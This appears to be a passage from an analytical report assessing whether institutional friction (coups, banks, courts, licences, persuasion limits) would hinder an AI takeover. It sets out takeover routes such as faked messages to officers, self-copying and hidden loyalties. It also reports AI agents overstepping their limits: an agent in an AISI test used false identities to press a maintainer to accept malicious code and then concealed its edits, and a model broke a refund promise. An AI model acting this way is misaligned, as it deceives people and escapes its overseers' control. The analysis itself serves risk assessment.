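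Disease is the other main objection. Smallpox killed huge numbers of people in Mexico during the war, including many leaders, and an epidemic may have helped start the civil war that divided the Incas just before Pizarro came. Critics of the post argued that a society that has lost most of its people can hardly organize a defence. Kokotajlo replied that disease did not help Albuquerque, and that even a 90 percent loss would have left the Aztecs and Incas far stronger on paper than the invaders. He added the caveat that small forces win in periods of chaos, but withdrew it after reading three long histories. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that his overall opinion had not changed.

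His reply about numbers is weaker than his reply about Albuquerque. When an army loses its commanders, its fighting strength can fall by far more than the share of soldiers killed, because the survivors no longer know whom to follow. But Albuquerque took ports and forts and did not try to govern the interior of India, so he needed much less from the local population.

Kokotajlo denies picking only the winners, pointing out that the two largest empires in the Americas both fell. But smaller Spanish expeditions often ended in disaster. Pánfilo de Narváez landed about 300 men in Florida in 1528 to conquer it, and four of them survived. Florida had no emperor to capture and no capital to seize. An empire with a single ruler and resentful subjects was easier to take over than many independent peoples, so an assessor should ask which of these a modern state resembles. A government in which courts,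 parliament and regions can act separately is in some ways like Florida.

### Coups and the appearance of winning

Coups are a better source of numbers because researchers have tried to list all of them. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) introduced one of the standard datasets. It defines a coup as an illegal and open attempt by the military or other elites within the state to remove the sitting executive, and counts it as a success if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts*, which uses their data, counts 491 attempts since 1950, about half of them successful. The success rate varies by country. In Haiti, 9 of 13 attempts succeeded, compared with 7 of 20 in Argentina. In August 2026 Powell and Thyne added a new attempt in Niger and announced that substantial revisions would follow, so these totals will change.

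A success rate of one half sounds high for a plan that depends on so many people. Naunihal Singh explains it in *Seizing Power* (2014), which draws on interviews with participants in Ghana's coups. He argues that most soldiers care less about who governs than about avoiding a fight with other soldiers and ending up on the winning side. A coup is therefore a coordination problem, in which each officer tries to guess what the others will do. Plotters win by making their victory look certain, which is why they seize the radio station early and announce that they are already in control. If enough officers believe the announcement, they stop resisting and the plotters do gain control.

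A simple calculation, not Singh's own, shows why belief matters so much. Let *s* be an officer's estimate of the chance that the coup will succeed. Let *F* be the cost of having backed a coup that fails and *S* the cost of having opposed one that succeeds. The officer does better by backing the coup if

*s* × *S* > (1 − *s*) × *F*,

which is the same as

*s* > *F* / (*F* + *S*).

If joining a coup that fails is as bad for an officer as staying out of one that succeeds, he joins once he thinks success is more likely than failure. If joining a failed coup is three times as bad, perhaps because courts impose long prison sentences, his estimate of the probability of success, *s*, has to exceed 0.75. The long sentences in Seoul should raise this threshold for the next group of Korean officers. But *s* depends on what everyone else appears to be doing, so a convincing broadcast can raise it above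 the threshold across a whole army within an hour, and a picture of Yeltsin on a tank can lower it again.

The belief that one side has won is the most worrying of the historical mechanisms, because it depends entirely on messages. An AI could send officers many such messages in the voices of people they trust. But its opponents could also broadcast, and people who know that voices can be faked may wait for confirmation from someone they can see, which would slow both sides down.

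Singh also found that coups led by the highest-ranking officers succeed more often than those that start in the lower ranks. Generals can call meetings, control communications and speak as if the matter were settled. The Soviet plotters had all these advantages and lost them by looking unsure, most famously at a televised press conference where the vice-president's hands shook. An AI with no official position would start below the lowest ranks, while one that already advised the general staff would start close to the top. The test of doing without people covers the separate question of whether AI systems could replace the soldiers altogether.

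### The plots that nobody counts

The figure of one half applies only to attempted coups. According to the same analysis, plotters will not act without some assurance of success, and coups occurred in only about 4 percent of more than 12,000 country-years (one country observed for one year). Many groups of officers must have considered a coup and given up.

Another dataset, the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, includes some of the missing cases. It lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies that never led to an attempt, from 1945 to early 2026. The success rate is 54 percent (472 ÷ 880) without the conspiracies and 41 percent (472 ÷ 1,161) with them. Neither figure includes undiscovered conspiracies, which would lower the rate further.

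Suppose that 1,000 groups of officers want power, 900 decide not to try because the odds are too poor, and 50 of the remaining 100 succeed. The success rate is then 50 percent for groups that try and 5 percent for all groups that want power. For an assessor who has estimated the chance that an AI will *want* power, 50 percent is the wrong figure to multiply by. It applies only to an AI that has weighed its chances and decided to go ahead, and that starts with something like a plotter's position inside the state.

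Seven days is also a short time to hold power, and very few coup leaders have gained control that people could not take back. Recent African cases show that a coup's outcome can depend on the first day or two. allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?* reports that soldiers in Benin announced on state television on 7 December 2025 that they had seized control, and that the government regained it a day later. Officers in Guinea-Bissau and Madagascar had succeeded within the previous two months.

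### A small team inside the computers

President Donald Trump created the US Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) by executive order in January 2025 to cut federal spending, and the businessman Elon Musk led it in practice. Although it was neither a coup nor a conspiracy, it is worth including because about a hundred people, many of them software engineers, tried to change an organization of more than two million, partly through central computer systems. Within weeks they had access to systems that handled federal payments, personnel records and contracts.

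The administration could stop things very quickly. It locked most staff of the US Agency for International Development (USAID) out of their offices and email in February, cancelled most of the agency's programmes and closed it in July. Across the government, about 150,000 employees accepted an offer to resign with several months' pay, and by the end of the year the federal workforce had shrunk by roughly 300,000.

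Courts reversed some of this, often only for a few weeks. In March, two federal judges ordered agencies to take back thousands of dismissed probationary employees, and higher courts suspended both orders in April. Another judge found that the dismantling of USAID had probably violated the Constitution, but an appeals court suspended that ruling within two weeks. A judge also barred DOGE staff from personal records at the Social Security Administration, and in June the Supreme Court restored their access. By the time a court could settle whether an action was legal, the employees had often found other jobs and the programmes had closed.

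Agencies reversed other cuts themselves because they needed the staff. The Energy Department dismissed employees who looked after nuclear weapons, then within days tried to call most of them back. Departments also resisted when DOGE asked for active cooperation. In February, federal employees received an email asking them to list five things they had done that week, and Musk wrote that he would treat silence as resignation. The heads of the FBI and several departments, all of them Trump appointees, told their staff not to answer. The personnel office then told agencies that replying was voluntary.

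DOGE did much worse at its stated purpose. Musk had first spoken of saving $2 trillion, but by October 2025 DOGE claimed $214 billion on its website. No single audit covers that whole figure. In August, when DOGE was claiming $52.8 billion from cancelled contracts, *Politico* could trace $32.7 billion of the claims to particular contracts and put the real savings on them at about $1.4 billion. Much of the difference arose because DOGE counted the most an agency could have spent under a contract, including money the agency had never planned to spend. Total federal spending rose in the 2025 fiscal year, mainly because pensions, health care and interest cost more, and DOGE could not cut those without Congress.

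DOGE is a closer match for an AI that the government has officially put to work than for one that has broken in. Access to central systems would remove many of the people between either AI's orders and their effects, but DOGE also had the president's backing. He gave the team its access, officials who objected faced dismissal, and the Justice Department defended the team in court. An intruder who took over the same accounts would have none of this support, and administrators could lock the accounts as soon as they noticed.

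### The cases on one checklist

The table applies Neustadt's conditions to the orders above. It omits the conquests because Cortés's allies were partners with their own aims and did not take orders in Neustadt's sense.

| Order | Leader plainly behind it? | Clear meaning? | Widely known? | Means to carry it out? | Right to give it accepted? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy German industry, 1945 | Yes | Yes | Among officials | Often not | Less and less | Most factories survived |
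| Storm the Russian parliament, 1991 | No | Partly | No | Yes | Disputed | No assault |
| Clear the Korean Assembly, 2024 | Yes, to commanders | Less so lower down | Martial law, yes; the order to clear, no | Yes | Disputed | Troops entered, but the members voted |
| Send drones to Pyongyang, 2024 | To a few people | Probably | No | Yes | Apparently | Drones flew |
| Invade Ukraine, 2022 | Yes | Not to many soldiers | Not beforehand | Less than Putin believed | Mostly | Invasion began, quick victory failed |
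| Close USAID, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Agency closed |
| Answer DOGE's email, 2025 | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Some departments refused |

USAID closed even though its staff and several judges disputed the order, and the drones flew although hardly anyone knew of the plan. In both cases a few people could do what the leader wanted. Accepted authority seems to matter most when an order needs many people to act, especially against their fellow citizens. Seven orders are far too few to establish this, but the pattern is consistent with the arithmetic of approvals.

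### How much weight to give each case

Failed orders are easier to find than successful ones because scholars write books about collapsed coups and projects that produced few jobs, such as the one in Oakland, but rarely about a tax office that sent out the right forms. Even during the attempt to impose martial law in South Korea on the night of 3 December 2024, people carried out many orders without argument. Pilots flew, police closed gates and clerks typed up the decree. A collection of famous failures can therefore show how orders fail, but it can't be used to estimate what share of them do.

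People who took part in a failed grab for power also have strong reasons to say that they resisted it. Speer was on trial for his life, and Cho faces prison. If Yoon had won, Cho might have described his actions that evening as loyal service. Later accounts therefore probably overstate deliberate disobedience after a failure and understate it after a success. Records made at the time, such as the helicopters' requests to enter Seoul's airspace, deserve more trust than later testimony.

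Secret orders distort the record in the opposite direction. A covert plan that works may never come to light, so known covert plans are more likely than others to have failed. Investigators looked closely into the drone flights, for example, only because martial law had failed. Open orders are a poor substitute for the missing cases, because secrecy changes how people respond. Yoon's televised declaration brought crowds and members of parliament to the Assembly within the hour, and a quiet plan would have given them no reason to come. A quiet plan would also have lacked the open authority that made police officers close the gates. For a step that an AI would have to keep secret, an assessor should use covert cases such as the drones and Putin's agents, and treat their failure rate as an upper estimate.

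Past leaders could not copy themselves, so Hitler had to leave the demolitions to Speer because he could not be in every factory, and Putin could not question each informant. An AI could put a copy of itself in every office that used computers, which might remove much of the control loss between levels. A copy could also survive a failed attempt that would have put a human plotter in prison, and try again with what it had learned. These are reasons to expect an AI to fail less often than the human cases suggest, mainly at planning, reporting and passing on orders.

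In Seoul, Yoon had enough commanders to pass on his order, and in Moscow, the Soviet plotters had enough tanks. The step that failed in both cases was getting armed men to act against a crowd, and more copies of the leader giving orders by telephone would not have changed what those men could see in front of them. An AI's copies might also share a weakness, so that whatever exposed one would expose the rest, whereas investigators of a human conspiracy have to catch its members one at a time.

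## Checking what contractors, banks and courts would let an AI do

Most steps in a takeover scenario are ordinary. An AI would have to rent servers, lease a building or hire an electrician, and at some point somebody would ask who the customer is. The customer has to be a person or an organization, because as of late 2026 no US state treats an AI system as a legal person, meaning an entity that can hold its own rights and duties. How much this would hinder an AI depends on how closely people check the customer's identity.

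### The law in late 2026

An AI cannot own property. The money in an account it manages belongs to the account holder, and the same is true of land, servers and shares.

An AI can form a contract but cannot be a party to it. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can form a contract that binds the person or company using the software, even if nobody has looked at the terms. But according to The Innovation Attorney, a legal newsletter, Delaware law holds a company to an agent's contract only if the agent had actual or apparent authority. Actual authority comes from the company's governing documents, and apparent authority from what the company has led others to believe. A supplier who receives a very large order from an AI therefore has good reason to phone a human manager.

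Banks have to check more closely, because US rules require them to form a reasonable belief that they know each customer's true identity. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes what a bank does before lending to a small company. The bank looks up the company in the state registry, identifies its managers and contacts them to confirm their authority, sometimes with notarized documents or a meeting in person. An AI cannot hold an account, but it can make payments from one if the holder allows it.

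The law is least settled on whether an AI could run a company. The directors of a Delaware corporation must be human, but the rules for limited liability companies (LLCs) are looser. In a 2023 essay in *Science*, John Nay and his co-authors argued that nothing in the law of several states clearly prevents an AI from operating a company with no human in charge. According to Government Technology, Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, told a state commission that an AI probably could not *start* an LLC because of the "human touches" in the state's rules. Both may be right, since an AI could make every decision in a company that a person had set up.

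A named human has to take part at several points:

- Somebody forms the company and signs the papers.
- A bank identifies the people who own or control it.
- A notary checks the identity of whoever signs a deed for land.
- A lawyer represents the company if it goes to a US federal court.

Each of these people could refuse, but will do so only if they use their own judgement. An owner who signs whatever the AI prepares satisfies the rule but does not constrain the AI.

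The owner may still have to pay for the AI's mistakes. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Responsibility is harder to assign when many agents are involved. Arbel and colleagues imagine a household that asks its AI to improve the internet connection. Agents from several companies work on the problem, and one of them uses a defence contractor's network without permission. By the time the FBI arrives, some of the agents no longer exist and nobody can tell which one approved the plan. Fourie (2026) notes in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* that after recent security incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, nobody has assigned responsibility for the AI systems' unauthorized actions to the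 companies or to individual developers.

### State laws against AI personhood

Idaho passed the first US law against AI personhood in 2022, followed by North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, a law review article, notes that Idaho's law also denies personhood to nonhuman animals and inanimate objects, and that Utah's adds land, weather and plants.

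Newer bills focus on AI. Tennessee's legislature passed one in April 2026 by 26 votes to 6 in the Senate and 93 to 2 in the House (AI Law Wiki, *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026*, 2026), and it has since become law. Oklahoma's House passed another by 94 to 2. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems nonsentient. It resembles bills in Missouri and Wisconsin that would bar AI from owning property or holding corporate office, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports that a Kentucky legislator is proposing that nobody be able to use AI to avoid criminal liability.

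*Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts such bills in twelve states since 2022, many with nearly identical wording. Their sponsors mainly cite religious belief, child safety and the wish to keep humans accountable. The essay opposes the bills as premature but takes no firm position on whether legal personhood would make AI safer. Personhood could give AI systems a reason to behave well, or let them lawfully build up wealth and power.

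For now these laws hardly change the obstacles an AI would face, because they mostly confirm that it cannot own anything. A person can still own a company and let an AI make its decisions, although a ban on AIs holding corporate office would come closer to preventing this. The laws mainly make it harder for a state to allow the kind of company Delaware is considering.

### Companies run by AI agents

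A Delaware bill would create the artificial intelligence company, or AIC. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, *Fortune*, 2026) explains that an AI agent would manage the AIC's daily business. The company could own property, take on debts, sue and be sued. "Anything that a company can do, the AIC can do as a company," the bill's main drafter told Spotlight Delaware. The AIC's single owner would not have to pay its debts except in cases such as fraud or a failure to give it enough capital. AICs could not be banks, and they would exist only in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial that would end after 30 months.

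The draft, the Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), still requires people at many points. One AIC cannot own another. The owner must sign most official filings, and whoever signs one affirms under penalty of perjury that it is accurate. The owner must also swear that it can terminate the AI agent. A human must be available to act for the owner, and the registered agent who accepts legal papers must have an office staffed during business hours. Six of a committee's ten voting members must approve each application. The committee would have 30 days to decide and could extend that by 30 more, so permission for an AI to run a company could arrive much faster than the contract for the Oakland hangar did.

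Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that AI agents will do business anyway, and that a ban would push them offshore, beyond the reach of any court. Both have an interest in the plan. Nay's company, Norm Ai, leads the partnership developing it. Delaware earns more than $2 billion a year from corporate taxes and fees, about a third of its revenue, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). The same article reports that the chairman of the House Oversight Committee demanded documents about the plan in October. Critics say that the owners of AI-run companies could collect the profits while avoiding responsibility for the harm. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reports that nobody had introduced the bill as of 19 November.

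Arbel and colleagues propose a similar but more general "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp. People would own it, and the AIs running it would hold a digital key to prove their authority. The AI in charge could give other agents limited permissions, such as spending up to $100. A public register would let a bank confirm a permission in milliseconds, whereas checking a human manager's authority can take days. They want the law to require registration, because some businesses would rather not know whom they are dealing with.

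Proponents of A-corps expect them to make AI easier to control. An AI with a lawful way to hold resources would have less reason to acquire them secretly, and the state could monitor and confiscate what it held openly. An AI that copied itself outside its company would have to either give the copy some of its assets or leave it without money for computing. Other A-corps that profited from trade would also have a reason to help stop one that broke the law.

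One objection is that an AI might behave well until it was rich enough to stop obeying. Arbel and colleagues reply that the threat of confiscation and the benefits of lawful trade would make rebellion less attractive. This is persuasive for an AI that still depends on its bank balance, but less so for one that has already spent the money on things a court could not easily seize, such as robots under its control. Confiscation also requires an investigator to notice the problem, a judge to act and a bank to comply.

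The human owner would be another check, able to withdraw the assets and close the company if they disliked what the AI was doing. But the owner might have little reason to look closely if the AI was profitable. A-corps would probably make misconduct easier to trace, but they would also remove delays for every AI that uses them, including a dishonest one.

Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, reject AI-run companies altogether. They argue that almost any rights for AI would lead step by step to human disempowerment, and they want natural persons to keep control of AI systems. They would require AI systems to be registered and their decisions to be readable in court. Arbel and colleagues also want registration and a traceable owner. The two sides disagree mainly about whether a human must control an AI-run business or only own it.

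### How long each check takes

| Check | When it applies | Usual length | What the business can do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Before an account opens, and again if activity looks unusual | Minutes to weeks | Anything that does not need the account |
| Licence or permit | Before an activity starts | Months to years | Plan and buy equipment, but not operate |
| Lawsuit | After a dispute or harm | Often years | Usually carry on, unless a judge orders it to stop |
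| Asset freeze | Once a court or authority suspects wrongdoing | Hours or days to impose, then weeks to years | Very little that costs money |

Identity checks take little time, but they recur. A bank that accepted a company in January can ask new questions in June if the payments no longer fit the business the owner described. A lawsuit takes much longer but may not slow anyone down until the judgment. An asset freeze can simultaneously stop every activity that depends on the frozen money, which makes it the most dangerous of these for an AI that keeps its funds in one place.

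Licences cause the longest delays before a project can begin, and faster thinking only partly shortens them. An AI could fill in an application in minutes, but the regulator may still need a public hearing or a year of environmental measurements. Connecting a project to the electricity grid causes similar delays. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that US power projects completed in 2023 had typically taken nearly five years from requesting a grid connection to starting operation.

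Some of these delays run at the same time, so a project takes as long as its slowest chain of steps. Suppose a data centre needs three months to buy land, then 12 for permits and 18 for construction, or 33 months in all. If the electricity connection takes 48 months from the start, the project takes 48 months. An AI that halved the time for permits and construction would finish the building after 18 months and then wait 30 months for power. An assessor should find the slowest chain and ask whether an AI could shorten it.

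### Shops run by an AI

In Project Vend (2025), Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set prices, wrote to suppliers and chatted with customers, while Andon Labs staff filled the shelves. The shop began with $1,000 and ended with less than $800.

Much of the loss came from the model trying to please people. Customers talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods. It gave Anthropic employees 25 percent off, even though they were nearly all of its customers. After one employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, it stocked metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. It also ignored an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost $15, and for a while it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist.

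In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models with better tools ran shops in San Francisco, New York and London, and most weeks were profitable. Anthropic also added an AI chief executive, but it was of limited help because it approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. More of the improvement came from fixed procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The AI shopkeeper still nearly agreed to a contract for future deliveries of onions before an employee pointed out that the United States has banned this trade since 1958.

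Journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* persuaded a version of the AI shopkeeper in their newsroom to give away its stock, buy a PlayStation and order a live fish. When Andon Labs added an AI chief executive there too, the journalists produced forged board documents to remove it from power. The shop lost more than $1,000. All these customers knew they were dealing with an AI and enjoyed tricking it, so they probably exploited it more often than ordinary shoppers would, though a professional fraudster would have more skill and a stronger motive.

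Andon Labs then opened a real shop, Andon Market, in San Francisco in April 2026. An AI agent called Luna chooses the stock, sets prices and hires employees, as Quinn describes. But Andon Labs took on the three-year lease and formally employs the staff. The landlord and workers therefore have a company to pursue if the shop fails, so their willingness to deal with the shop is weak evidence of whether they would accept an AI with no company behind it.

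### Agents that hire people

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents search for people and pay them for errands. Tens of thousands of people signed up within days, and the founders later claimed hundreds of thousands, but far fewer jobs were available. A reporter for *Wired* offered his services for two days and earned nothing, and much of the work he found was publicity for AI start-ups. In a study of 303 of the site's job listings, about a third had come through software connections of the kind an agent uses, and people had presumably typed in most of the others. None of these figures measures how often an agent has hired someone who then did the work, because a job can be listed without being completed.

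The sign-ups do show that plenty of people will consider working for an AI, so finding willing workers is unlikely to be the main obstacle for small jobs. Describing the job well, choosing someone reliable and checking the result are more likely to be difficult.

In 2025, AI agents in a project called AI Village had to write a story and gather 100 people to celebrate it. Twenty-three people came to a public park in San Francisco, where a human volunteer hosted the evening. Arbel and colleagues cite the event as evidence that AI systems can already plan and host live events, but the agents depended on the volunteer to host it in person. The guests gave up one evening for something new and amusing, and would have needed better reasons to come every week.

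### How far AI can change people's minds

In the largest published experiment on AI persuasion, by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues in *Science* (2025), nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models and rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. The most persuasive version of the AI moved people by 15.9 points on average, and those who had disagreed at first by 26.1. In the conversations that the researchers followed up, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained after a month. If the 15.9-point effect faded at the same rate, about 6 points would be left.

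Training a model for persuasion and telling it to fill its replies with information increased its persuasiveness more than tailoring its arguments to the individual did. But the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate, so an AI that relied on them with officials would risk being caught by anyone who checked what it said.

Attitudes towards candidates were harder to change. Before the 2024 US presidential election, Hause Lin and colleagues ran an experiment, published in *Nature*, in which a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Effects in Canada and Poland were around 10 points. Thomas Costello and colleagues (2024) had about 2,200 believers in conspiracy theories discuss their beliefs with GPT-4. Belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the drop lasted at least two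 months.

People who change their opinions do not necessarily act on them. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in later experiments with almost 15,000 people, some of whom could sign real petitions. Talking to the AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the conversations that changed attitudes most did not reliably lead to the most action, so an assessor cannot estimate obedience from attitude scores.

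Signing a petition takes a few seconds and costs nothing. The participants had also agreed to read what the AI wrote, and many were paid to do so. A busy official can ignore the message, ask a colleague or wait for the election. A shift of a few points across a population could decide a close vote, but it is weak evidence that an AI could get a particular regulator to sign a permit that might end her career.

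### The maintainer who refused

In July 2026 an AI tried to pressure a stranger without anyone telling it to. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing whether seven models could solve a cybersecurity challenge. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took unauthorized actions against real people or organizations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorized actions, and an OpenAI model took the other two.

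In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. A maintainer of the project had to approve the change. The agent researched the maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, as Scientific American also reports. After somebody publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. It also sent files and messages to people directly. One member of the public became suspicious and opened the code in a purpose-built isolated environment.

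The maintainer's refusal protected the project, but it did not stop the agent or alert the people running the test. AISI discovered what its agent was doing on 28 July, because its own security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. The agents had been acting this way since 25 July, and AISI ended all the runs within about an hour of the alert. A refusal therefore does not always expose a covert plan, even when the person refusing suspects something.

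AISI had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible by legitimate means. AISI could not tell to what extent the agent believed the people were real. In a follow-up published in October, it replayed the scenario and found that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks.

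One refusal is not enough to estimate a failure rate, and AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. A human attacker, or a team, had already succeeded with a slower version of the same approach. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years doing useful work for XZ Utils, a widely used compression program. Meanwhile, other accounts complained that its overworked maintainer was too slow, and he eventually shared control. In 2024 Jia Tan added a hidden back door, which a Microsoft engineer discovered by chance a few weeks later. The agent in the AISI test had only days, so its failure is weak evidence about what an AI could do if it could wait for two years.

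### Errands and lasting commitments

A courier can unwittingly help an AI by delivering a parcel, and the AI could replace the courier at little risk. It could also hire several people for the same errand. If each has a 30 percent chance of doing it properly, and they fail independently, the chance that at least one of four succeeds is 76 percent (1 − 0.7⁴ = 0.76). On small tasks, unreliable workers therefore constrain an AI much less than their individual failure rate suggests.

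Land, electricity and licences are different because the provider is tied to the customer for years. A landlord wants to know who will pay the rent in the third year. In July 2025 Ohio's utility regulator approved terms requiring large new data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, whether they use it or not. They must also show that they can afford it, and they must pay a fee if they cancel. The utility asks for this because it has to build lines and substations that would be useless if the customer disappeared.

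An AI could not get around such a condition by contacting four utilities, because usually only one serves a given site. It would need a company with real money, a credible history and people to answer for it. It could build or buy such a company, or work through someone who already owned one, as Karnofsky's AIs would through their human allies. The Delaware trial would not be an easy alternative, because a 12-year electricity contract would outlast the 30-month trial by nearly a decade, and an applicant would have to explain in advance how it would meet any obligation that continued after the trial ended.

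Licensing rules often require a professional to take responsibility, such as an engineer who approves a building or a pharmacist who answers for a store of medicines. These professionals may still approve things carelessly, but they can lose the right to practise, so they have a stronger reason to ask questions than a courier does.

### Which obstacles better models would remove

The shopkeeper lost money mostly because of the model's limits. It forgot costs, invented facts and gave in to anyone who asked nicely, but newer models reduced these faults within a year. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 over a simulated year in Andon Labs' simulated vending business, partly by promising a customer a refund and not paying it. A model that bargains hard is less easy to cheat, but if it cheats others, they may complain, take their business elsewhere or sue.

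Better models should also write clearer job descriptions, check work more carefully and keep a false identity consistent for longer. A more patient agent might also have given the maintainer less reason to be suspicious and refuse. But careful software projects would still have a second person review the work, though this would help less if maintainers were too busy to read what they approved.

A more capable model would still not be a legal person. It would need an owner, and that owner would still face identity checks, licensing periods and the possibility of a freeze. Greater capability also would not shorten a 12-year contract or make a utility willing to build a substation for a customer with no assets. These obstacles exist because institutions want somebody to hold responsible, and they apply to honest and capable human customers too.

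Institutions can change too, but for other reasons. Delaware could decide within a year or two to let AI agents manage companies, and Ohio could forbid them to hold property. Banks could accept an AI's digital credentials because their competitors did. An assessor should therefore update the estimate for running a shop when a new model comes out, and the estimate for owning land or opening an account when a legislature or a bank changes its rules.

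## Testing whether an AI could do without human organizations

A bank's identity check or a colonel's refusal protects people only if the AI needs that bank or that colonel. People who doubt that friction offers much protection usually argue that machines will replace the staff who could refuse, that people will hand over the work voluntarily, or that better technology will make large organizations unnecessary. Each of these could be true of some steps in a takeover but not others, and all of them would take time.

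### Replacing the people who might refuse

Even dictators need soldiers to use force, civil servants to run the government and workers to keep the economy going. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, treats this dependence as one of the main checks on power throughout history, because soldiers and officials can refuse orders they think are wrong. AI staff could remove this check if their makers built them to obey a single person. In Seoul in 2024, the colonel who controlled the airspace held up the army's helicopters for 40 minutes. If software had been doing his job, any delay would have depended on whom it was built to obey.

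Forethought is mainly concerned with human plotters, such as a head of state, a general or the chief executive of an AI company. But an AI seeking power for itself would need to replace the same people. It might also let a human plotter do much of the work. Forethought notes that AIs only pretending to be loyal could help someone stage a coup and then take power themselves.

A plotter could seize power without first automating the whole state. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the rest of the army from intervening, so the minimum is a force of drones and robots that could do the same. These machines would have to be fully autonomous, because a pilot who flies a drone or a mechanic who services a robot every night could refuse to help.

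The AI developer's staff matter even earlier, because they are the most likely to notice a hidden loyalty in a system they are building. Forethought describes a chief executive who replaces employees with obedient AIs and orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation passes the loyalty to the next until one runs military equipment. Civil servants and most other workers could be replaced later, because a plotter can seize a capital without automating jobs such as tax collection, though somebody has to do them afterwards.

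The best objection is that people would have to approve, buy and install their own replacements. An army cannot acquire robot battalions without generals, legislators and testers, and any of them might ask who would command the machines. The friction would then occur during the years of procurement instead of on the night of the coup. Forethought agrees that armed forces will be cautious, but expects competition between countries to weaken that caution, especially in a crisis. The officials would also be approving a weapon rather than a coup, so they would have much less reason to refuse than the soldiers outside the Korean parliament had.

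Procurement gives a government time to set conditions. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers and let nobody direct enough of it to stage a coup. It also wants AI systems to follow the law, although it admits that this is hard to specify for a constitutional crisis in which authorities disagree about what is legal. An assessor can judge a human army partly by how often soldiers have refused orders, but would have to judge an automated army by how the machines were trained and who can give them orders.

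### Handing over the work

An AI might not need stealth to replace people. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns about AI far more capable than people, publishes essays whose authors speak for themselves. One of these, *Takeover Not Required*, describes two hypothetical investment firms with equally good trading AIs. One firm has a team study every recommendation before acting on it, and the other follows its AI blindly. Once such AIs reliably outperform human traders, the second firm makes far more money because it can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day.

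The author expects the same pressure in every industry and points out that it has already changed how AI companies behave. Safety researchers used to debate how strictly developers would isolate an advanced AI from the internet. Developers now routinely let models write and run code with little supervision because this is useful and profitable. People also tend to give the most work to the best system available. By the time an AI could threaten humanity, it would therefore probably already be running much of the economy.

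Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control even without any AI plotting against them. In their account, economies and governments serve people partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting, going on strike and choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people's labour and thought to function. For over a century, about 60 percent of US economic output has gone to pay for labour, and consumer spending now makes up about 70 percent of that output. A government that depends on taxes from workers has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. That reason would be weaker if most of the government's revenue came from the profits of AI companies.

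In the mild outcome that Kulveit and his co-authors describe, people stay comfortable, perhaps on income from shares or the state, but have less and less influence over what the economy produces. In the severe one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can no longer afford basic necessities. Companies that grew rich by replacing workers could also pay for lobbying and advertising in favour of replacing more.

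Organizational friction offers little protection against this kind of change, because each company approves only the purchase of some software and nobody gets the chance to refuse a takeover. Friction may even speed the change up, since a manager whose staff ignore instructions has a good reason to try an AI instead. For example, a frustrated administrator would like to replace employees such as the nurses in Udaipur, whose attendance no official could enforce for long.

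Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the main case against a rapid handover in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They distinguish between inventing an AI method, turning it into a product, and getting people to use it. They expect the last step to take decades, as it did with electricity. Nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, factories had gained little from electric power, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganize the work.

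Organizations adopt AI most slowly where mistakes do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as estimating the risk that a defendant will commit another crime. Most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. A newer tool that hospitals used to detect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in the developer's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. It had based its predictions partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

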